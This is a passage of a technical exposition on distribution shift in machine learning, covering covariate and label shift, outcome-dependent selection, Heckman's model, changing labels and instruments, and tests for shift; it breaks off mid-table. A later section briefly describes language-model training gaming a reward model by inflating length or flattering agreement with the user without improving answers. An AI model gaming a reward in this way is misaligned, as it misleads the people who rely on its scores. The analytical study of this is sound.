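One of their examples is gene splicing, in which a cell cuts up and rejoins copies of its genes. Genomes differ between species, but the splicing process is probably much the same. A model that learns how a sequence determines splicing in one species may therefore work in another.

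In a causal problem, the mechanism is p(y|x). If the mix of inputs changes, the principle gives no reason to expect p(y|x) to change with it, so covariate shift is the natural assumption. In an anticausal problem, the mechanism is p(x|y), and the natural assumption is label shift. Schölkopf and colleagues use handwritten digits as an example. A person's intention to write a 7 produces the hand movements that produce the image. If a post office starts handling more mail for an area with 7s in its postcodes, it receives more 7s, but people still write each 7 the same way.

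The principle is a default expectation and can be wrong in a particular case, because one event can change both the cause and the mechanism. The smoking ban, for example, probably changed both people's habits and, through passive smoking, the risk that goes with them. In an anticausal problem, vaccination can make a disease rarer and its symptoms milder, which changes both p(y) and p(x|y).

### How a change in label frequency moves the posterior

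Bayes' rule gives the training posterior as

p(y|x) = p(x|y) · p(y) / p(x).

Under label shift the target has the same p(x|y), so its posterior is

q(y|x) = p(x|y) · q(y) / q(x).

Suppose there are two labels, 1 and 0. Dividing the posterior for label 1 by the posterior for label 0 gives the odds of label 1, and p(x) and q(x) cancel. Comparing the two populations then gives

target odds at x = k · training odds at x,

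where k = [q(1)/q(0)] / [p(1)/p(0)]. The factor k is the same at every x and depends only on how common the labels are.

Suppose a test is positive for 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy people. The disease affects 1% of the training population and 20% of the target population.

| Per 10,000 people | Training | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, positive test | 90 | 1,800 |
| Healthy, positive test | 990 | 800 |
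| Sick, negative test | 10 | 200 |
| Healthy, negative test | 8,910 | 7,200 |
| Probability of disease after a positive test | 8% | 69% |
| Probability of disease after a negative test | 0.1% | 2.7% |

Here k is (1/4)/(1/99), or 24.75. The odds of disease after a positive test rise from 1/11 to 9/4, although the test works as before.

An analyst who sees only the test results finds that the share of positive tests has risen from 10.8% to 26%. If they assume covariate shift and apply the training posterior to the new mix of results, they estimate that 2.2% of the target population is sick, when the true figure is 20%. More training data would not correct the estimate.

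The best decision changes too. In training, the disease is unlikely even after a positive test, so the classifier with the fewest mistakes predicts "healthy" for everyone. In the target population, that classifier is wrong for 20% of people, while one that follows the test result is wrong for 10%. Methods that assume label shift can correct the posterior by using the new label frequencies in Bayes' rule.

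### When both assumptions hold

If the label frequencies change, k is not 1, so multiplying the odds by k leaves them the same only if they are zero or infinite. With two labels, covariate shift and label shift can then hold together only if the classes are separable, meaning that no input occurs with both labels. For example, if a test is positive for every sick person and for no healthy person, the probability of being sick given the test result is the same at any prevalence.

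In their textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2021) note that the covariate shift assumption holds for deterministic labels even when the label causes the features. They often prefer label shift methods in such cases, because a short list of label frequencies is easier to work with than a distribution over complicated inputs.

With more than two labels, the condition is weaker. Labels that can occur at the same input must become more or less common by the same factor. Suppose a clinic cannot tell two viruses apart by their symptoms but always recognises a broken arm. If both viruses become three times as common, the probability of each virus given the symptoms stays the same.

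Both assumptions nearly hold when the classes are almost separable. If a test is positive for 99.9% of sick people and 0.1% of healthy people, the probability of disease after a positive test is 91% at a prevalence of 1% and 99.6% at a prevalence of 20%. This probability changes by 9 percentage points, compared with 61 for the weaker test.

### Features that mix causes and effects

Medical records usually contain both risk factors, which help to cause a disease, and symptoms or test results, which the disease causes. von Kügelgen, Mey and Loog (2019), in *Semi-Generative Modelling*, show that covariate shift can hold for the two kinds of features together. Let x_C stand for the causes of the label and x_E for its effects. If the two populations differ only in how common the causes are, then in both of them

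p(y|x_C, x_E) = p(y|x_C) · p(x_E|y) / Σ p(y′|x_C) · p(x_E|y′), summed over all labels y′.

The frequency of the causes does not appear on the right-hand side, so a change in it leaves the posterior fixed.

Suppose the disease affects 20% of people with a certain risk factor and 1% of people without it, and the test is right 90% of the time. The share of people with the risk factor rises from 10% in training to 50% in the target population.

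| | Training | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Disease after a positive test, with the risk factor | 69% | 69% |
| Disease after a positive test, without the risk factor | 8% | 8% |
| Disease after a positive test, risk factor not recorded | 21% | 51% |

The covariate shift assumption holds for the test result and the risk factor together but fails for the test result alone. When both are available, the importance weights depend only on the causes. In this example, the weights are 5 for people with the risk factor and 5/9 for people without it, whatever their test result. This makes them easier to estimate when the records contain many symptoms.

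The formula requires that only the distribution of the causes changes. It can fail if the target hospital uses a less sensitive test, which changes p(x_E|y), or if the disease spreads for a reason missing from the records, which changes p(y|x_C). von Kügelgen and colleagues also assume that the causes affect x_E only through the label, but they note that covariate shift does not require this. Covariate shift can still hold if smoking causes a cough in people without cancer, as long as the chance of a cough for each combination of smoking and cancer stays the same. To rely on covariate shift here, one has to know which features are causes, which are effects, and what the change directly affects.

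Sometimes neither covariate shift nor label shift holds. Suppose a virus spreads through schools, raising its prevalence from 1% to 20% among children and leaving it at 1% among adults. The probability that a child who tests positive is infected rises from 8% to 69%, so covariate shift fails. Label shift also fails, because a larger share of the infected are now children. For such cases, *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) proposes assuming that label frequencies may change differently in each group, here children and adults, while the distribution of the remaining features stays fixed for each combination of group and label.

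### Selection that depends on the outcome

Selection on the outcome changes the posterior by the same arithmetic as label shift. It multiplies the odds of a positive case given features x by a/b, where a is the chance that a positive case with those features enters the training data and b is the chance that a negative case with those features does. The same happens with messages collected behind an old spam filter.

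Suppose 20% of patients have a complication after an operation. Staff file a record for 80% of the patients with a complication and 20% of those without one. Out of 1,000 patients, the files contain 160 of the 200 with a complication and 160 of the 800 without. A model trained on these files learns a complication rate of 50%.

With the same recording habits, other true rates change as follows.

| True rate | Rate in the records |
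|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 90% | 97% |

The distorted rates depend only on the ratio of a to b, so filing 8% and 2% of the cases would produce the same rates from a tenth as many records.

Developers sometimes select on the outcome deliberately. If 1% of transactions are fraudulent, they may keep every fraudulent transaction and only one in 99 genuine ones, so that the two classes are equally common in training. This multiplies the odds of fraud by 99. When the resulting model gives a transaction a 90% probability of fraud, the true probability is about 8%. In the volume by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Storkey notes that practitioners often don't correct for this, sometimes because the classifier seems to work better without the correction. They then implicitly treat a missed fraud as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, which may not be what they want.

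Selection on the outcome can also be accidental. Hein, in the same volume, gives the example of predicting income from a questionnaire that richer people are less likely to answer. Storkey mentions collections of handwritten characters from which someone has removed the illegible ones. This can remove some characters more often than others, because people may write them less clearly.

It can be hard to tell whether selection depends on the outcome. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) discusses a dataset of skin photographs labeled by biopsy. Doctors take a biopsy only if the lesion looks suspicious. If they also consider something unrecorded, such as a patient's remark that the mole has been growing, the posterior changes, as it did when loan officers made exceptions after good interviews.

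Selection on both the features and the outcome can create a relation that does not exist in the population. Suppose 10% of people have a broken leg and, independently, 10% have an infection, and a hospital admits everyone who has either and nobody else. Among its patients, 10% of those with a broken leg have an infection, compared with all of those without one, since an infection is the only other reason for admission. A model trained on these patients would predict a lower risk of infection for people with a broken leg. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox.

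### Heckman's model

Heckman dealt with selection that depends on the outcome through unrecorded factors. The model has two parts:

y = f(x) + ε,

and y enters the sample only if ν > g(x).

In the application to women's wages, ε stands for everything unrecorded that affects the wage a woman could earn, and ν for everything unrecorded that affects whether she takes a job. The function g(x) sets how high ν has to be. Heckman assumed that f and g are linear and that ε and ν together follow a bell-shaped distribution. If the correlation between ε and ν is ρ, the average recorded wage at x is

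f(x) + ρσ · m(x),

where σ is the standard deviation of ε and m(x) is the average of ν among the women who work, with ν scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

For example, suppose women with children and women without could both earn an average of €20 an hour, with σ = €4 and ρ = 0.5. If 84% of the women without children work, m is 0.29 and their average recorded wage is €20.58. If 50% of the women with children work, m is 0.80 and their average recorded wage is €21.60. A regression fitted to the recorded wages would therefore estimate that having children raises a woman's hourly wage by about €1.

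Under the bell-curve assumption, the share of women with features x who work determines m(x), so one can estimate m(x) without knowing the wages of women who don't work. The correction depends on that assumption, though Storkey lists later methods that relax it.

### When the best classifier survives

Selection on the outcome can change the posterior without changing the most probable label, as in the spam filter example. Hein gives the exact condition in terms of a selection index,

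d(x) = (a − b) / (a + b),

which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when selection favours neither label at x. Let η(x) = 2p(1|x) − 1, which is positive when most of the recorded cases at x are positive. If a and b are both above zero, the best decision is the same in both populations when

|η(x)| ≥ d(x) if η(x) is positive, and |η(x)| ≥ −d(x) if it is negative.

In the surgical records example, d is 0.6. The records exaggerate complications, so where most recorded patients have no complication, the same is true of all patients. Where most recorded patients have one, the decision is right only if η is at least 0.6, which means a recorded rate of at least 80%. The decision is therefore wrong where the recorded rate is between 50% and 80%, which corresponds to a true rate between 20% and 50%.

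Hein also limits the damage. If d(x) is never further from zero than δ, the best classifier for the training population makes at most

δ · Pr_q(|η(x)| < δ)

more errors on the target than the best possible classifier. With δ = 0.6, these are the cases whose recorded rate is between 20% and 80%. If they make up 10% of the target population, selection adds at most 6 percentage points to the error rate.

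Usually a and b are unknown, but it may be enough to know what share of the cases at x enters the data. Suppose a bank approves 80% of applicants with certain features and 70% of those borrowers repay. Then at least 56% of all applicants with these features would repay, even if every rejected applicant would have defaulted. "Will repay" is therefore the right prediction for this group, however the bank chose whom to approve. If the bank approves fewer than half of the applicants, we cannot determine the right prediction in this way, even when every borrower repays.

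These results apply to the best possible classifier, which a sufficiently flexible method approaches as the data grow. A simple model can fail even when the best classifier stays the same. Hein trained two support vector machines on 200 points from a checkerboard pattern, then changed how common each square was, which is pure covariate shift. The flexible machine's error rose from 5% to 8%, while the error of the one restricted to a straight boundary rose from 29% to 72%, much worse than guessing.

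### How far causal direction can guide the choice

Schölkopf and colleagues tested a consequence of their principle. If p(x) contains no information about p(y|x) in causal problems, extra unlabelled inputs from the same population should not improve predictions in those problems, though they may in anticausal ones. They sorted 31 regression datasets by causal direction, then re-analysed published results for them. Unlabelled inputs reduced the error in all seven anticausal datasets and usually made little difference in the nine causal ones. The p-value was 0.016 for the anticausal group, the lowest possible with seven datasets in the test they used, and 0.65 for the causal group.

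This is only indirect support for using causal direction to choose between covariate shift and label shift, because each dataset came from a single population. The experiments tested whether unlabelled data help, not whether p(y|x) stays fixed when the population changes. The sorting also relied on the researchers' judgement, and 15 of the 31 datasets did not clearly fit either group. An analyst will often have the same difficulty classifying a new dataset.

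The argument also assumes that no hidden common cause influences both the features and the label, as disease severity influences both treatment and recovery. If there is one, the posterior can change whether the features cause the label or the label causes the features. Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018) note in *Generalization in anti-causal learning* that such problems have something in common with anticausal ones.

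Researchers disagree about the causal direction between images and their human labels. Kilbertus and colleagues regard most machine learning tasks as anticausal, including digit recognition, where the writer's intention comes before the image. *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift* (2023) gives objects that cause sensory observations as an example of label shift. But annotators look at an image before they choose a label, which suggests the opposite direction. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) attributes this view of digit recognition to a 2019 paper by Arjovsky and co-authors, and *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) treats the prediction of labels from medical images as causal. *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2020) takes a third view, that hidden factors produce the image and the label.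 For example, a pathogen can cause both the changes on a scan and the laboratory result behind the diagnosis.

Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether someone could have changed the label by editing the image before it was labelled. Editing a photograph of a skin lesion could change a dermatologist's visual grade, so predicting the grade from the photograph is a causal problem. The same edit could not change a biopsy result, so predicting that result is anticausal. The direction depends on where the labels came from, and a dataset's documentation may not include this. Even when the labels are known to come from radiology reports, the direction is unclear, because the radiologist may have relied on blood tests as well as the scan.

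Overlooking the source of the labels can lead to the wrong assumption. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists differences between patient populations as a common reason for covariate shift in medical imaging. If the labels are biopsy results and the disease is more common in one population than another, the causal argument supports assuming label shift instead.

The dispute hardly matters for clearly written digits, because the classes are almost separable and both assumptions nearly hold, but it matters for ambiguous ones. Suppose a scrawl is equally likely to have been meant as a 1 or a 7, and 7s then become four times as common relative to 1s. If the label records what the writer meant, the probability of a 7 given the scrawl rises from 50% to 80%. If the label records what an annotator sees, the probability stays the same, unless the annotators know that 7s have become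 common and start reading more such scrawls as 7s.

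## Failure when labels, instruments or people's behaviour change

The covariate shift assumption concerns the recorded features and labels, so it can fail when people or instruments change how they record them. For example, if an annotator starts reading more ambiguous scrawls as 7s, the class probabilities for those images change even though the images stay the same. The assumption can also fail when people change their features once they know that a model will be used to judge them.

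### A different label for the same input

Suppose some chest X-rays show a faint haze. One radiologist reports pneumonia in 80% of these scans and another in 30%. If each reads half of the scans, 55% are labelled "pneumonia". If the second radiologist reads 90% of the scans in the target population, the share falls to 35%, although the patients and scans have not changed.

The assumption can hold even when the radiologists disagree. A posterior of 55% is ordinary label noise, and it stays fixed as long as each kind of scan goes to the same mix of readers with the same habits. If the mix changes but each reader's habits don't, recording who read each scan and using that as a feature would restore the assumption.

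Models trained on one hospital's chest X-rays often do worse on another's. Pooch, Ballester and Barros (2019), in *Can we trust deep learning based diagnosis?*, attributed this to differences between the images, which depend on the equipment and its settings. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, argued that the labels are the problem. They trained models on four large public datasets, totalling over 200,000 X-rays, and tested each model on the other datasets. Predictions of an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs transferred well, while those of "infiltration" transferred worst. They reasoned that if only the images differed, one would not expect over half of the findings to transfer well and the rest to vary so much. This evidence is suggestive at most, because a poorer scanner could hide a small nodule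 and still show an enlarged heart clearly.

The better evidence comes from images with two sets of labels, because equipment can't explain disagreement about the same image. Other groups had relabelled some of the X-rays in a dataset from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). For pneumonia, agreement between the new and original labels was as low as 10% on the F1 score, which measures the overlap between two sets of positive cases. If each set marks 100 images as pneumonia, a score of 10% means they share only 10. Two of the relabelling projects agreed better with each other, at 73% for lung opacity, the one finding they both labelled.

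Cohen and colleagues recommend treating a prediction as "NIH pneumonia" instead of plain pneumonia. They also advise hospitals against retraining a model on local data, because the model may only learn local labelling habits. A hospital does need a model that has learned those labelling habits if it wants to predict what its own radiologists will report, but knowing who has pneumonia requires better labels.

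In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 50,000 images that researchers use to compare classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the images show objects from several classes. With the new labels, the measured accuracy of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose language model that accepts images, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while that of EVA-02, a supervised image classifier, stayed at about 91%.

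Part of GPT-5.4's gain comes from more lenient scoring, which now accepts any of an image's new labels. Leniency matters much less for the 2,763 images whose single new label contradicts the old one. GPT-5.4 gave the new label for 46% of these and EVA-02 for 36%, although EVA-02 is much more accurate overall. A likely reason is that EVA-02 learned the old labelling habits from ImageNet's training images. However, the annotators could see suggestions from other models, some similar to GPT-5.4, and Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that these may have influenced the new labels.

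### Labels for the output of language models

Developers of language models collect labels by showing people two responses to a prompt and asking which is better. They use these choices to train a reward model, which scores new responses, and then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, split the distribution of such data into three factors:

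Pr(prompt) · Pr(two responses | prompt) · Pr(choice | prompt, two responses).

The first two factors make up the feature distribution, and the third is the posterior. In data from LMArena, a public site where users compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, a dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered the chance of winning by 14 points.

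These figures don't prove that the posteriors differ, because the two datasets contain different requests, and users have good reason to reject a refusal of a harmless request. But Movva and colleagues looked at the strongest examples from LMArena and found proper refusals of toxic requests that had lost to unsafe answers.

They then reversed the labelled choice in 1,000 of these pairs, left every prompt and response unchanged, and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its accuracy on other skills did not change significantly. Changing a modest number of labels can therefore reverse what a reward model learns about safety, even when the inputs stay the same.

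Written instructions only partly keep such labels stable. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) describes several reasons why annotators disagree about whether a response is safe. Some make mistakes, such as judging the user's request instead of the response. Others face a case that the policy doesn't settle, or hold different values, for instance about sexual content. Better instructions can reduce mistakes and unclear cases, but a new pool of annotators with different values may still label the same responses differently.

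When the labelling policy changes, the correct labels change too, but an LLM judge may not adjust its labels to match. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) describes a test that keeps the text fixed and changes the policy, for example by no longer counting sexual content as unsafe. A judge that relies on its earlier safety training will keep giving the old labels.

Importance weights can't correct a change in labelling. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) discusses companies that ask a language model to answer surveys in place of customers. Weights can correct the mix if the simulated panel has too many young city dwellers, but they can't correct the answers if the simulated young city dwellers say "yes" more often than real ones would.

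### A different reading of the same quantity

Features can change their meaning in the same way. Storkey, in the volume by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, calls this domain shift and gives inflation, lighting and units of measurement as examples. He assumes that the label y depends on a true but unrecorded quantity x₀. The data contain only x = f(x₀), and f differs between the two populations, so the relation between y and x changes even though the relation between y and x₀ stays fixed.

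Suppose a borrower's risk of default depends on what their income can buy. In the training year, 5% of borrowers with an income of €40,000 default, and 8% of those with €32,000 do. Prices then rise by 25%, so €40,000 buys what €32,000 used to. The default rate at a recorded income of €40,000 rises from 5% to 8%, even though purchasing power affects default in the same way as before.

Dividing the later incomes by 1.25 restores the assumption for the converted feature, as long as the conversion is known and reversible. No conversion can recover a difference that a new instrument doesn't record, such as two shades of grey that a cheaper scanner merges.

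If the conversion is unknown, Storkey suggests estimating it from the feature distributions. For example, cameras differ in gamma, the power to which they raise the brightness of each pixel. Given two photographs of a similar scene, you can choose the power that makes their brightness distributions match.

This works only if the scenes are similar. If the second camera also takes more pictures at night, matching the distributions will brighten scenes that really were dark. Darker images can come from a different camera or from darker scenes, and an analyst can't always tell which from unlabelled images alone. The analyst should convert the features only if the camera caused the difference. Photographing the same objects with both cameras would show whether it did.

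### When the instrument is a language model

Many companies use one language model, the judge, to score the responses of another. The judge is a measuring instrument, so changing it can change the scores even when the responses stay the same. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, had the same judge model score about 1,500 responses twice, the second time with instructions to be stricter. Average helpfulness fell by 0.152 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 45% of the scores stayed the same. Someone who saw only the averages would think the product had got worse.

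The correlation between the old and new helpfulness scores was 0.90, so converting the new scores to the old scale could restore much of their old meaning. The average verbosity score moved by only 0.025, but the correlation was 0.60, so a stable average doesn't show that an instrument still measures the same thing. No simple adjustment of the scale would make the old and new verbosity scores agree closely.

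Li separates the two explanations by having the current judge repeatedly score a fixed set of responses that people have already rated. A change in the product can't affect these responses, so a shift in their scores points to the judge. The set must be large enough, and the judge must score responses from it often enough. In simulations where the judge's scores dropped by 0.25 and the product stayed the same, scoring one of 200 responses at every fifth step correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. With 50 responses and a check at every twentieth step, the method wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 runs. The method also assumes that the human ratings remain a valid standard, so the labelling problem would return if people changed what they count as a good response.

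### Noise in an unchanged instrument

The assumption can fail for a noisy reading even if the instrument stays the same. The likely true value behind a reading depends on how common each true value is in the population, just as a positive test for a disease is more likely to be correct where the disease is more common.

This explains much of the drop in accuracy that Recht and co-authors found in 2019 when they built a second ImageNet test set, ImageNet-v2, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set. To make the two sets comparable, they matched the images on selection frequency, the share of annotators who agree that an image shows a given class. They estimated this share from about ten annotators per image.

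Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, compare the matching to sorting coins. Suppose one pile contains coins that always land heads and another contains fair coins. If we flip every coin ten times and keep only the fair coins that landed heads each time, the two sets have identical records, but the fair coins will land heads only half the time afterwards. The new images came from a pool of Flickr photographs, many of which probably fitted their class poorly. The same high reading was therefore more likely to be due to luck for a Flickr image than for an ImageNet image.

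"Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication" attributes most of an apparent conditional shift between ImageNet and ImageNet-v2 to noise in the measured selection frequency, the share of annotators who judge that an image matches its label. Classifiers were much less accurate on ImageNet-v2 images than on ImageNet images with the same recorded frequency. The original measurements put the average frequency at 71% for ImageNet and 73% for ImageNet-v2, but 40 new annotators per image gave averages of 85.2% and 80.7%. After correction for the noise, 3.6 points (± 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

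Using more annotators per image reduces the problem. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which the matched set is a mixture of the intended distribution and the unfiltered Flickr distribution. Under their example settings, the intended distribution makes up 71% of the mixture with ten annotators per image and 91% with 40. The covariate shift assumption still holds approximately when the noise is small compared with the real differences between inputs.

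Systematic errors can have the same effect as noise. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that a judge's score can stop indicating the same quality even if the judge and the prompts don't change. If the judge favours long answers and a new model writes longer ones, a given score now indicates lower quality than before. The model's developers may not have intended this, but anyone who benefits from a high score has a reason to look for such errors.

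### People who respond to the model

*Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a loan applicant with $40,000 of debt and $20,000 of savings. The lender's model subtracts ten points for each dollar of debt and adds five for each dollar of savings. If the applicant uses all their savings to pay down the debt, they gain 200,000 points for the lower debt and lose 100,000 for the lower savings. Their score rises, although their savings minus their debt is unchanged.

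Whether such a response breaks the covariate shift assumption depends on how it affects the outcome. Suppose 90 of 100 applicants with low debt would repay a loan, as would 60 of 100 applicants with high debt. Half of the high-debt applicants then move to low recorded debt, either by paying off what they owe or by hiding it.

| | Before | Half pay off their debt | Half hide their debt |
|---|---|---|---|
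| Applicants with low recorded debt | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| Repayment with low recorded debt | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Repayment with high recorded debt | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Repayment overall | 75% | 82.5% | 75% |

In this example, paying off debt is a real improvement because it makes the applicants as reliable as those who had low debt all along. The posterior therefore stays fixed and only the feature distribution changes. Hiding debt is gaming, which changes the feature but not the outcome. The last two columns have the same recorded features and therefore the same importance weights, so a lender who assumes covariate shift predicts 82.5% in both cases.

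The posterior can change even when people really improve. If paying off debt raised these applicants' repayment rate only from 60% to 75%, the rate among all applicants with low recorded debt would fall to 85%. The posterior can also change for those who keep their debt. If the more reliable half of the high-debt group pays off its debt, the remaining half repays less often than the whole group did. The assumption holds if people whose features change have the same chance of each outcome as those who already had the new features, and if those whose features stay the same are typical of their old group.

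Chen and colleagues assume covariate shift in one of their models of how people respond. They contrast it with the classic work on strategic classification, which treats every adaptation as gaming. In another of their models, people imitate successful peers, which produces a label shift. Both models are assumptions used to prove theorems, and a lender can tell which one fits its case only from repayment data. Those data arrive late because the target distribution depends on the lender's own model and doesn't exist until that model is in use.

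Spammers respond to filters almost entirely by gaming them. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues introduce their volume with the example of a spam filter that took years to develop, during which the types of spam changed. Spammers can evade such a filter by writing messages unlike anything in the training data. This need not change the posterior for familiar messages, but the filter has no overlapping training data for the new ones. Spammers can also imitate genuine mail. Suppose the filter has learned from 1,000 messages that look like ordinary invoices, of which 20 were spam. If spammers add 500 messages with the same features, the probability of spam rises from 2% to about 35%. The label shift assumption fails too, because the spammers have changed what spam looks like.

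Training a language model against a reward model creates a similar situation without a human adversary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls it "the alignment analogue of covariate shift", because people judged one distribution of responses and training then produces another. The posterior stays fixed if the features are the complete text and the same kind of people would judge it in the same way. The remaining difficulty is limited overlap, since the new responses may be unlike any that people have judged.

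The comparison with covariate shift fails when the reward model relies on a few features of the text, such as its length or whether it agrees with the user. These features may be correlated with good answers in the feedback data, but training can increase them without improving the answers, much as applicants can hide their debt without reducing it. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) added flattering agreement to preference data and varied how strongly it was correlated with correct answers. In the worst case, an ordinary reward model chose the better response 47% of the time, slightly less often than a model that gave random scores. Because the experiment set the correlation artificially, the result shows how badly a reward model can fail when the correlation changes, but not how much training a language model would change it.

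## How violations are detected, and how common they are

Unlabelled target data can't show whether the covariate shift assumption is true. They show how often each input occurs in the target, but the assumption is about the probability of each class given the input, and any such probabilities are compatible with any input distribution.

Suppose the pollster from the earlier survey uses the same model in a second city, where 60% of people also live in the centre and 40% in the outskirts. If people there think like those in the sample, 90% of the centre and 40% of the outskirts say yes, and the model predicts 78% of answers correctly. If only 10% of the centre and 60% of the outskirts say yes, it predicts 22% correctly. The pollster can't tell these cases apart from the city's address register, which is the same in both.

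*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves a general version of this. Even someone who knows the full training distribution and the target input distribution can determine an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if their assumptions allow only one target posterior. Assuming covariate shift with overlap meets this condition, but the resulting accuracy estimate depends on that assumption and so can't test it. Any method that estimates accuracy without labels therefore works for some kinds of shift and fails for others.

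More inputs make the estimate of q(x) more precise but can't show which of the compatible posteriors produced the labels, according to *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026).

Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out label shift, but they can never rule out covariate shift. Suppose a test is positive for 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy people. Under label shift, those rates stay the same in every population, so the share of positive tests must lie between 10% and 90%. A share of 95% would rule out label shift.

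Many monitoring tools nevertheless check only the inputs, because labelling everything that passes through a deployed system is unrealistic. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) notes that these tools rely on the inputs and the posterior often changing together, and that they miss a change in the posterior alone. If a recession doubles the default rate among the same kinds of borrowers, such a tool raises no alarm. It would raise one after the smoking ban, even though the risk for any given smoking habits had stayed the same.

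### Tests that use target labels

If some target data is labelled, the weighting identity can be used to check the covariate shift assumption. Under that assumption, the weighted accuracy on the training data estimates the accuracy on the target. The pollster's weighted accuracy was 78%. If the pollster now questions 400 randomly chosen people in the second city and the model classifies 70% of them correctly, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time, so either the assumption is false or the weights are wrong. The check can miss a violation if the model's accuracy rises in one district and falls in the other.

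A full test compares the training and target posteriors at every input. When only a few inputs are possible, we can estimate them by counting labels. If 60 of 100 training messages with certain features are spam, and 90 of 100 target messages with the same features are, the gap is about five times its standard error. With ten messages from each population, counts of 6 and 9 could easily arise by chance. A filter with 30 yes-or-no features has so many possible inputs that most will have no messages.

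Continuous features are harder still, because no two cases share exactly the same input. In *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, Lee, Cha and Kim (2024) prove a limit on what tests can do with such features without further assumptions. If a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time whenever the posteriors are equal, it also detects any real difference at most 5% of the time. That is no better than ignoring the data and raising an alarm at random 5% of the time.

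Suppose 30% of training patients with a blood pressure near 140 have heart disease, compared with 60% of target patients. This looks like a violation, but the same class probabilities in both groups could produce these data. The risk could be 30% whenever the tenth decimal of the reading is odd and 60% whenever it is even, with nearly all training readings odd in that place and nearly all target readings even. A test that inspected the tenth decimal would have the same problem with the twentieth. A valid test must rarely raise an alarm in any of these cases, so it must also rarely raise one when a real violation produces the same data.

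Testing whether class probabilities stay fixed requires an assumption such as smoothness, as does learning from one population to predict in another. The assumption rules out cases nobody expects, such as heart disease depending on the tenth decimal of a measurement.

Lee and colleagues describe two ways to build a test under some such assumption. One is to combine both samples in a single table, with a column for the population each case came from. The posteriors are equal exactly when this column gives no further information about the label once the features are known. Statisticians call this property conditional independence and already have many tests for it. These tests are designed for data in which the number of cases from each population varies at random, but here the analyst has fixed both numbers. Lee and colleagues solve this by discarding a small random number of cases, and prove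 that the tests keep their large-sample guarantees.

The other way is to weight one sample so that its features match the other's, then compare the two samples on features and labels together. For example, an analyst can train a classifier on both to tell weighted training cases from target cases. If the weights are right and the classifier beats chance on new cases, the class probabilities given the features must differ between the samples. If the weights are wrong, the classifier may beat chance only because the features still differ, and the analyst will report a violation that doesn't exist.

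Hu and Lei developed a test of this second kind. It gives each case a score for how unusual its label is for its features, then ranks the target scores among the weighted training scores. If the posteriors are equal, a target score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. *De-Biased Two-Sample U-Statistics With Application To Conditional Distribution Testing* (2024) refines the test by correcting for bias from estimated quantities. The test requires very few assumptions about the two distributions, but it still needs a good estimate of the density ratio, so it doesn't contradict the impossibility result.

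*Testing Equality of Conditional Distributions via Generative Models* (2026) describes how some older tests compare only the average label at each input. Such a test would find no difference between two cities where flats with the same features have the same average price but very different price spreads. Newer tests compare the whole distribution of the label, but this is still hard when the inputs have many features.

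### Splitting a drop in accuracy

A test gives only a yes or no, and with enough data it will detect differences too small to matter. Developers usually want to know how much of a model's extra error comes from a changed posterior. Cai and colleagues designed their decomposition, DISDE, to measure this. It requires labelled data from both populations, but only enough from the target to evaluate a model, not to train one.

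Let r_p(x) be the model's expected loss at x when labels follow the training posterior, and r_q(x) its expected loss when they follow the target posterior. The difference between them at a given x can come only from the posterior. But r_p(x) has no meaning where training inputs never occur, and r_q(x) has none where target inputs never occur. Cai and colleagues therefore compare the two on a shared feature distribution,

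s(x) ∝ p(x) · q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)],

where the sign ∝ means that the values are scaled to add up to 1. An input is common under s only if it is common in both populations.

There is no sample from s, so the method reweights the training and target samples. A domain classifier, the same kind that can estimate importance weights, gives the probability c(x) = q(x)/[p(x) + q(x)] that an input from an equal mix of the two came from the target. Dividing s(x) by p(x) also gives c(x), so each training case gets the weight c(x). By the same reasoning, each target case gets the weight 1 − c(x). Both weights lie between 0 and 1, whereas ordinary importance weights can become very large. If the two samples differ in size, the analyst has to adjust the classifier's probabilities before computing the weights.

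The total change in error is then the sum of three terms, where E_s, E_p and E_q are averages over inputs from s, p and q:

1. E_s[r_p(x)] − E_p[r_p(x)], the change from training inputs to shared inputs under the training posterior;
2. E_s[r_q(x) − r_p(x)], the change from the training posterior to the target posterior on shared inputs;
3. E_q[r_q(x)] − E_s[r_q(x)], the change from shared inputs to target inputs under the target posterior.

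Suppose a model makes predictions for three age groups.

| | Young | Middle-aged | Old | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training population | 60% | 30% | 10% | |
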